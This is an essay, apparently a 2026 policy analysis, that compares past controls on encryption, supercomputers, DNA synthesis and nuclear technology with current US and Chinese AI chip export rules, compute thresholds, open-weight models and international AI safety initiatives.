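Governments had presumably built such machines in secret, since EFF described its own only as the first unclassified one. But the price had fallen. The project's leader, John Gilmore, said in O'Reilly's announcement of the accompanying book that if a civil-liberties group could do it, "practically anyone else can too". EFF published the designs only on paper because of the export rules. COSIC, a research group at the Belgian university KU Leuven, then took on the job of scanning in the code, according to its *EFF DES Cracker Source Code*.

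DES was already in 281 foreign products and 466 American ones, by a count that EFF cited. The US government had begun looking for a replacement in 1997, and in 2000 it chose a cipher by two Belgians, one of them at KU Leuven. Its keys had at least 128 bits, 72 more than those of DES. If code-breaking machines doubled in speed every 18 months, an attacker would need 108 years to make up the difference. Users regained a huge margin of safety at very little cost, which few other defences against a spreading capability offer.

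### Code-breaking with AI in 2026

A longer key helps less if someone finds a flaw in the mathematics. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a digital signature scheme. HAWK was a candidate US standard meant to resist future quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. Nobody had deployed it, so no users had to replace it.

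RSA, one of the most widely used encryption systems, relies on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its prime factors. The record for factoring an RSA challenge number had been 829 bits since 2020, but it was broken twice this September. PostQuantum.com reported that Eric Lu of the company Cognition reached 862 bits on 3 September and Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits on 19 September. Both used AI agents to adapt free software to graphics chips and ran it on idle machines. Weis warned that many organisations with large numbers of such chips could now break 1024-bit keys. Most websites moved to 2048-bit keys years ago, so the danger is mainly to older equipment.

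In 1998 the method for breaking DES was already widely known, and only the hardware had been expensive. With HAWK, the difficult part was finding the weakness, which used to require scarce mathematical expertise. The $100,000 cost is within reach of a small company or a criminal group. Access to Mythos Preview was still limited, but a thief with a similar model would have kept the flaw secret until people were using HAWK.

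### The rising limits on fast computers

Because computers are physical objects, they should have been easier to control than code, and for a time they were. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) reports that before the 1990s there were only a few supercomputers in the world, almost all made by American companies. Japan, the other main producer, agreed with the United States in 1984 to coordinate sales. A Western committee called CoCom could stop a member from exporting to the Soviet bloc. After the Cold War, the poor state of Soviet-bloc technology suggested that CoCom had worked, though central planning must also have contributed.

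Officials rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and required a licence to export any machine above a limit. From 1996 the limit depended on the destination, so the figures from that year onwards are for civilian buyers in countries such as China, Russia and India.

| Date announced | Limit without a licence |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS |
| 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS |
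| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS |
| July 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS |
| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, doubling about once a year, because ordinary machines would otherwise have needed licences. By 2004 a new desktop computer could perform 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least thirty times the 1992 threshold for a supercomputer. The last rise in the table reportedly followed the arrival of Intel's Itanium chip. A popular server with 32 of these chips reached 190,000 MTOPS, exactly the new limit.

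Even the higher limits applied only to single machines. GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) found that people had linked freely available computers into clusters that performed up to 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the then-current limit. One such cluster was in India, a country the limit was meant to restrict. Officials at the Los Alamos laboratory told the auditors that people worldwide had the skill to build clusters, but that running them was harder because staff had to do by hand much of what a supercomputer's software did automatically.

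In three reports, GAO also criticised the government's reasons for relaxing the limits, which focused on what it could still control more than on the harder question of what an adversary could do with the computers. *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998) concluded that the 1996 increase in the limits relied on a Stanford University study that lacked evidence for its claim that such computers were uncontrollable. *More Thorough Analysis Needed to Justify Changes in High Performance Computer Controls* (2002) found that the case for a later increase concentrated on which computers were already available. *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the government's report to Congress still did not fully cover the military uses and security risks that the law required it to assess.

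The limits were also hard to enforce. Russia evaded the licensing rules to obtain 16 IBM computers, which it installed where the Soviet Union had designed its hydrogen bomb. After two years of negotiation, it moved them to a commercial centre in the same town. China did not allow any checks on delivered computers until 1998. By January 2002 the United States had a backlog of about 700 inspections, some of them for machines no longer advanced enough to need a licence.

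President Clinton said in January 2001 that he supported ending the controls, but a 1998 law required him to keep them. The government went on using MTOPS until 2006. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) then introduced a measure that gave less weight to systems made from ordinary processors:

adjusted peak performance = weight × peak calculations per second

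The government multiplied a computer's speed by 0.9 if it was a vector computer, a specialised design it considered more important for national security, and by 0.3 otherwise. The new limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops (trillion calculations a second), so an ordinary computer could reach 2.5 teraflops without a licence and a vector computer 0.83. Officials chose the limit partly because Chinese clusters built from commodity parts were already among the world's fastest computers. They also expected manufacturers to produce a chip by the end of 2007 that would score 0.0384 weighted teraflops, which meant about twenty chips would reach the limit.

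The Bureau of Industry and Security raised the limit again after reporting to Congress in 2011, and the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) records another increase. The Bureau's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) raised the limit from 29 to 70 because servers for banks and hospitals were about to exceed it. Officials expected the new limit to last a few years and predicted no change in the number of licence applications.

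### What this suggests for AI compute thresholds

The thresholds in European and Californian AI law are likely to become outdated in a similar way, and smaller companies that cross them will ask legislators to raise them. Raising them could exempt models whose dangerous abilities have not changed. Raising the supercomputer limits had a similar effect. Engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS. By 1996 civilians in China could buy machines seven times as fast without a licence, although a 958-MTOPS computer was still just as useful for designing aircraft.

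AI laws count all the operations used in training, however many machines share the work, so they avoid the loophole that clusters created. But regulators only had to raise the supercomputer limits over time. To keep covering a particular ability, they would have to lower an AI threshold as training methods improve.

An outdated AI threshold also does less immediate damage than an outdated export limit. The export limits were meant to keep computers away from foreign weapons laboratories, so they failed once those laboratories could build clusters. An AI threshold that is too low gives some harmless companies unnecessary paperwork, and one that is too high causes officials to miss a model they should have examined.

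For export controls, the most important difference between AI chips and the supercomputers of 2000 is the number of manufacturers. By 2000 anyone could assemble a cluster from parts on general sale, whereas AI developers still depend largely on TSMC. The AI chip market is therefore closer to the supercomputer market of 1984 than to that of 2000. But the supercomputer controls also depended on there being few producers and no good substitute made from cheaper parts, and they lost much of their force within about fifteen years of the agreement with Japan.

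### Horsepox and mail-order DNA

In January 2018, researchers at the University of Alberta reported that they had recreated horsepox, a virus related to smallpox, using DNA ordered by mail. They wanted to develop a better smallpox vaccine, and the work cost about $100,000. Horsepox is not thought to be a serious danger to people.

The result worried governments because of what it implied for smallpox, which vaccination had wiped out by 1980. Only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, are authorised to keep the virus. Guarding two laboratories is much simpler than monitoring every company that sells DNA. The project would be harder for others than its price suggests, because the team had long experience with this family of viruses. Screening DNA orders might not have stopped it, because the customer was a university with a legitimate purpose.

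### How suppliers screen orders

Companies that make DNA compare each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If an order matches, they investigate the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to fill it. Many belong to an industry consortium with a common screening procedure. Gammack, writing as the head of one such company, calls the arrangement "largely an honor system" in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Screening costs money and delays some orders, so a supplier that skips it may win business from those that screen.

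Gammack also expects AI to make the databases less reliable, because it can help design dangerous sequences that don't closely resemble anything in nature. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that in June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among those who asked Congress to make screening compulsory. They warned that a lack of knowledge has kept people who want biological weapons from getting them, and that AI could weaken that barrier. Hellman, whose cryptography work the NSA had once tried to contain, also signed the request.

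On 5 November the White House issued a national screening policy. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out its terms. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, which have to:

- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code
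- verify their customers and report suspicious orders
- keep records for at least eight years

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test the screening software by trying to defeat it. The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA. New ones must run only jobs that approved software has authorised. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The full policy takes effect in October 2027.

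A privately funded laboratory, company or individual can still buy from a supplier that screens nothing. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which wants a law covering everyone, points out that suppliers with no federally funded customers have little reason to pay for screening. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*, includes further objections from two researchers. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worries about sequences below the 50-nucleotide limit, especially since no supplier sees what a customer buys elsewhere. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to take back older benchtop machines, and that scientists can alter a pathogen without ordering DNA.

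NIST also has to do the work without guaranteed funding. Drew Endy of Stanford University still considers the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress.

Congress could close the largest gap by requiring every gene-synthesis company to screen its orders and customers. A bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026 would have the Commerce Department impose this requirement, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The House has its own version, and a California bill would impose similar duties within the state. Neither federal bill had become law by mid-November.

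Other governments are at a similar stage. Britain issued voluntary guidance in 2024, and the European Commission proposed binding rules at the end of 2025. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that the United States could spread screening without a treaty by making it a condition of selling to American customers. This should work on foreign suppliers that want to sell to Americans, but other suppliers would have no reason to change.

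### Why nuclear controls lasted longer

Vermeer's comparison of four technologies offers part of the explanation.

| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| High barriers to entry | Yes | Falling over time | No | No |
| Physical assets that governments can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

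Encryption posed serious risks, but it was inexpensive and involved nothing physical to control. The genetics column describes research at the time of the 1975 Asilomar conference, not today's DNA trade. Scientists had paused some experiments on combining DNA from different organisms, and about 140 people, including a Soviet delegation, met in California to agree on how to resume them safely. Almost all researchers kept to the pause. In 2018, when the field was much larger, a Chinese scientist announced the birth of gene-edited babies despite similar warnings, and colleagues who knew of his plan had not stopped him.

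Vermeer attributes much of the difference to agreement between the government and the people it wants to regulate. The NSA's understanding with academics held for a while, then broke down when officials stopped listening to industry. Better consultation would probably not have saved it, because once shops and banks depended on encryption, they wanted the same strong ciphers that the NSA wanted to keep from its targets. Any effective control would have hurt them. Nuclear inspectors had no such conflict with power companies, which had no use for bomb-grade uranium.

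Supercomputers, which Vermeer leaves out, show that having a physical product to control is not enough either. Officials could count the machines, but the count became much less useful once many cheaper computers together could do the same work, whereas plutonium has no such substitute.

DNA synthesis may be easier to control than encryption or computers. Most customers do not want dangerous sequences, so screening burdens them little, and suppliers themselves are asking for a law. But screening by suppliers will become less effective as laboratories make more of their own DNA. The rule for benchtop machines therefore matters, and the older machines already in use are a problem.

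Vermeer advises governments to be wary of any AI policy that depends heavily on controlling software or model weights. A developer that keeps its weights private can still check its customers before serving them, as a DNA supplier does.

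## Whether rules hold when firms in other countries can build the same thing

American controls on encryption failed partly because foreign companies could sell the same ciphers. Chinese AI developers can now match much of what leading American developers build, some months later. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted a nuclear treaty and could pressure their allies. The United States and China have no such agreement about AI, so the US government has tried to restrain Chinese developers on its own, by limiting their access to inputs they have to buy.

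### How a national rule reaches a foreign company

A government can't send inspectors into another country without permission, but it can set conditions for suppliers and customers under its jurisdiction. American law still applies to Nvidia's advanced chips when they are abroad, so a foreign company that bought them legally may need an American licence to resell or transfer them.

China would not need Nvidia if it could make equally good chips in large numbers, so Washington also restricts the machines used to make them. Under its foreign direct product rules, it claims authority over some foreign products because they were made with American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) extended this claim. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs describes the aim as delaying China's development of advanced AI and weakening its chip industry.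 The Dutch government has cooperated and has never let ASML sell its most advanced machines to China. Few states matter for chip-making tools, and most are American allies, so the fourth condition nearly holds.

Governments can also apply pressure by controlling access to customers. The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that offers a model in the Union, wherever the company is based, but it has little effect on a developer with no European customers. The United States can also cut a foreign company off from American suppliers. In July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened Chinese developers with sanctions and trade restrictions for copying American models, according to Singh's *Why Moonshot AI's launch has put Chinese startups in US crosshairs*.

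### The rule on overseas data centres

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy the best chips could rent time on them in another country. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, mainly to serve this demand.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. A data centre that later starts serving such customers also needs a licence. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting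 GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule applies worldwide, including to chips in foreign-made servers.

The Bureau measures computing power as total processing performance:

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on the 16-bit numbers common in training, which gives it a score of about 16,000. The limit of 12 million equals roughly 750 H100s. At 40 per cent of capacity, these would take about seven months to do the 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations that Epoch AI estimates for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and more than ten years to do 10²⁶. So a Chinese developer can still rent enough for experiments and small models, but hardly enough for a flagship model. Splitting one large run between sites would not help, because the Bureau counts data centres that work together as one.

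The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to the four South-East Asian countries and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company that meets reporting requirements. The Bureau threatened to impose import restrictions and tighter export rules on countries that tolerate evasion. A week later, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturers to stop sending servers to the four Asian countries. Washington did not need those governments' consent because it could instruct the supplier.

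A court might still decide that the Bureau has exceeded its powers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the Bureau used to advise cloud companies that renting out computing capacity was not an export. The Bureau also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. It now says its 2023 rules already banned supplying chips for such rentals. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

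### What Moonshot expects

Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents the computing power it trains on and prefers foreign suppliers. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. If it loses all its overseas computing power, its major releases will probably be at least 12 months apart, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times based on unnamed sources. One source expected Kimi K4 around mid-2027 and thought capacity in China could not make up the shortfall.

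Longer gaps between releases would matter even if each new model were as close to the frontier as the last. If the leaders improve steadily,

average lag = lag on release day + half the time between releases

Suppose each new Moonshot model matches what American companies had seven months earlier. With a release every six months, Moonshot would be ten months behind on average, and with one every twelve months it would be thirteen months behind. Less frequent releases by Moonshot would add less to China's overall lag, because other Chinese developers release models in between.

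Moonshot has looked for computing power in Europe, where the same rule applies to large rentals of American chips. It also plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training. It reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre.

Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) missed its November target for GLM-5.5. The company was already behind schedule before the new rule, so the rule can't have caused the original delay. One source blamed the delay partly on American companies' defences against distillation. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), officials presented the rule as closing a way around existing chip controls. Those controls don't address distillation.

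Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects defences against distillation to slow updates to existing models first, and limits on rented computing to affect the large training runs behind flagship models, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

### Whether chip controls slow Chinese developers

Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by 4 to 14 months, with an average of seven. This gap is consistent with chip controls working but does not prove that they do. The controls began in October 2022, so the data include no earlier period for comparison, and American developers have other advantages. For example, Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025.

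Recent tests differ widely on the size of the gap between Chinese and American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Britain's AISI and the American CAISI measured how well models turn flaws in the Chrome browser into attacks. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* covers a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis of LiveBench, a general test. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* gives scores from an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

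| Test | Date in 2026 | Leading US score | Leading Chinese score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser attacks | July | 76.2 (average of several models) | 32.2 (Kimi K3) |
| LiveBench | October | 83.4 | 81.1 (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) |
| Artificial Analysis index | Late November | 65 | 47 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |

Bloomberg Intelligence concluded from the LiveBench result that Chinese developers were finding ways around the controls, but a test on which both models do well is weak evidence of how they compare on the hardest tasks. In the browser test, the leading American models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 cases, while Kimi K3 did so in none. Rankings also change quickly. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 was third in the world in July and ninth by September.

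Leaks make the controls harder to judge. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. That sum would buy roughly 96,000 H100s at the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, over three times as many as a 100-day run of 10²⁶ operations needs. The White House also alleged that Moonshot had obtained servers with Nvidia's latest chips and used more computing power in Thailand. If so, Kimi K3 is evidence of poor enforcement, but little evidence of what Chinese developers could do without American chips.

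The controls may also encourage China to replace those chips. Z.ai and DeepSeek are already working with Huawei. Chan expects the gap to widen in the near term, but thinks China's industry could become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time.

### Why an open-weight release escapes

Chip controls affect a Chinese developer while it trains a model. Once the developer publishes the weights, an American hosting company can run the model on legally bought chips. A chip shortage also gives Chinese developers a reason to publish. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* described in 2025 how Moonshot struggled to serve its users, while foreign companies could host the same model on their own hardware.

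Conditions on cloud services don't help either, because a user who downloads the weights doesn't need an account with the developer. A government could ban companies from using a model, but compliance would be hard to check because a company can retrain the model and rename it.

Kimi K3's size only partly limits who can use it. Its files take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's suggested set-up uses at least 64 AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Few people can run the model at home, but a hosting company can run it for thousands of customers.

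### American companies that use Chinese models

On 20 November, two Republican committee chairs in the US House of Representatives, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results of a seven-month investigation. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, they learned from the companies that Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, DoorDash has deployed several Chinese models, and Anysphere built the main model for its coding tool, Cursor, on a Moonshot model.

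The chairs want to bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, and to remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also want stronger American open-weight models. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, supports strengthening American models but finds the chairs' account of the security risks vague. The chairs warn that ordinary tests might miss hidden problems, which is true of any AI model.

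In August, 60 per cent of American requests through OpenRouter, a service that directs users to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. OpenRouter's customers probably care more about low prices than most, but its figures also leave out companies that run open-weight models themselves.

Some opponents of regulation argue that strict rules at home would push more users towards Chinese models. The existing price gap weakens this argument when it is applied to inspections. If safety rules added 10 per cent to the price of an American model that already cost 30 times as much as a Chinese one, it would cost 33 times as much, and few customers would switch for that reason. The argument is stronger when applied to sudden restrictions on access, because a company that lost Fable 5 overnight in June had a good reason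 to keep a model that no official could withdraw. In July the House Committee on Homeland Security worried that American companies would have to choose between "expensive or restricted" American models and cheap Chinese ones.

A related argument is that slowing American developers would let China overtake them. Amodei accepts that the American lead limits how much they can slow down. If Chinese developers kept their pace, a seven-month lead would allow two or three of the 60-to-90-day waits Amodei has proposed. Qian doubts that any lead would feel large enough, because officials who fear losing the race can always find another Chinese advantage to worry about. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but it lacks the chips to turn that into an AI lead.

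### China's own export controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers installing restricted models overseas but not using them through a website, an app or a programming interface. It exempts technology that developers have already made public in papers or open-source releases, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

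ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that, until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance. The list could let Beijing stop a new model's release before the weights are public, which no American export rule could do to a Chinese developer. It is unclear whether officials would use this power for safety, for commercial advantage or hardly at all.

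### The Paris Call and the UN deadline

Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The signers included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Those who signed promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

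Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera. No one has agreed to a text for that framework, and the Paris Call, which does have signatories, sets no deadline. Neither initiative has commitments from both the United States and China.

Companies' signatures make some difference. OpenAI and Anthropic can share an incident alert without waiting for a treaty, and they made their promise even though the US government did not. But a company cannot bind its competitors, and its government can overrule it. For example, the US government's unpublished review framework might stop American developers from letting other governments test a model. Chemical companies helped write the ban on chemical weapons, but governments signed it and passed laws that applied even to companies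 that had not taken part.

### Whether two governments could control the frontier

Supporters of a deal between the United States and China stress that it would need few parties. The two countries have nearly all the leading developers, and together they have great influence over the supply of chips. MIRI's draft treaty starts with the same two governments. Sceptics such as Horowitz and Kahn expect the technology to spread anyway, and Moonshot's recent behaviour supports them. When Anthropic and OpenAI made distillation harder, Moonshot reportedly turned to models from Google and Meta, so a single developer with weak defences can undo the precautions of the others.

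Chan judges Chinese progress by how well models trained entirely on Chinese chips perform. Paul Triolo, a consultant who also spoke to VOA, calls 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether such chips can sustain long training runs. If they can, Washington would have much less power to hold China back, but a deal would still be possible because Beijing could restrict Huawei's chips as Washington restricts Nvidia's.

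A deal would fail if developers elsewhere could keep up without help from either country. Evidence of this would be a model from a third country within about seven months of the frontier, built by a developer that had no large supply of restricted chips, no published weights to start from and no access to a leading model's answers. If both governments enforced strict limits for several years and no such model appeared, supporters of a deal would have the better case.
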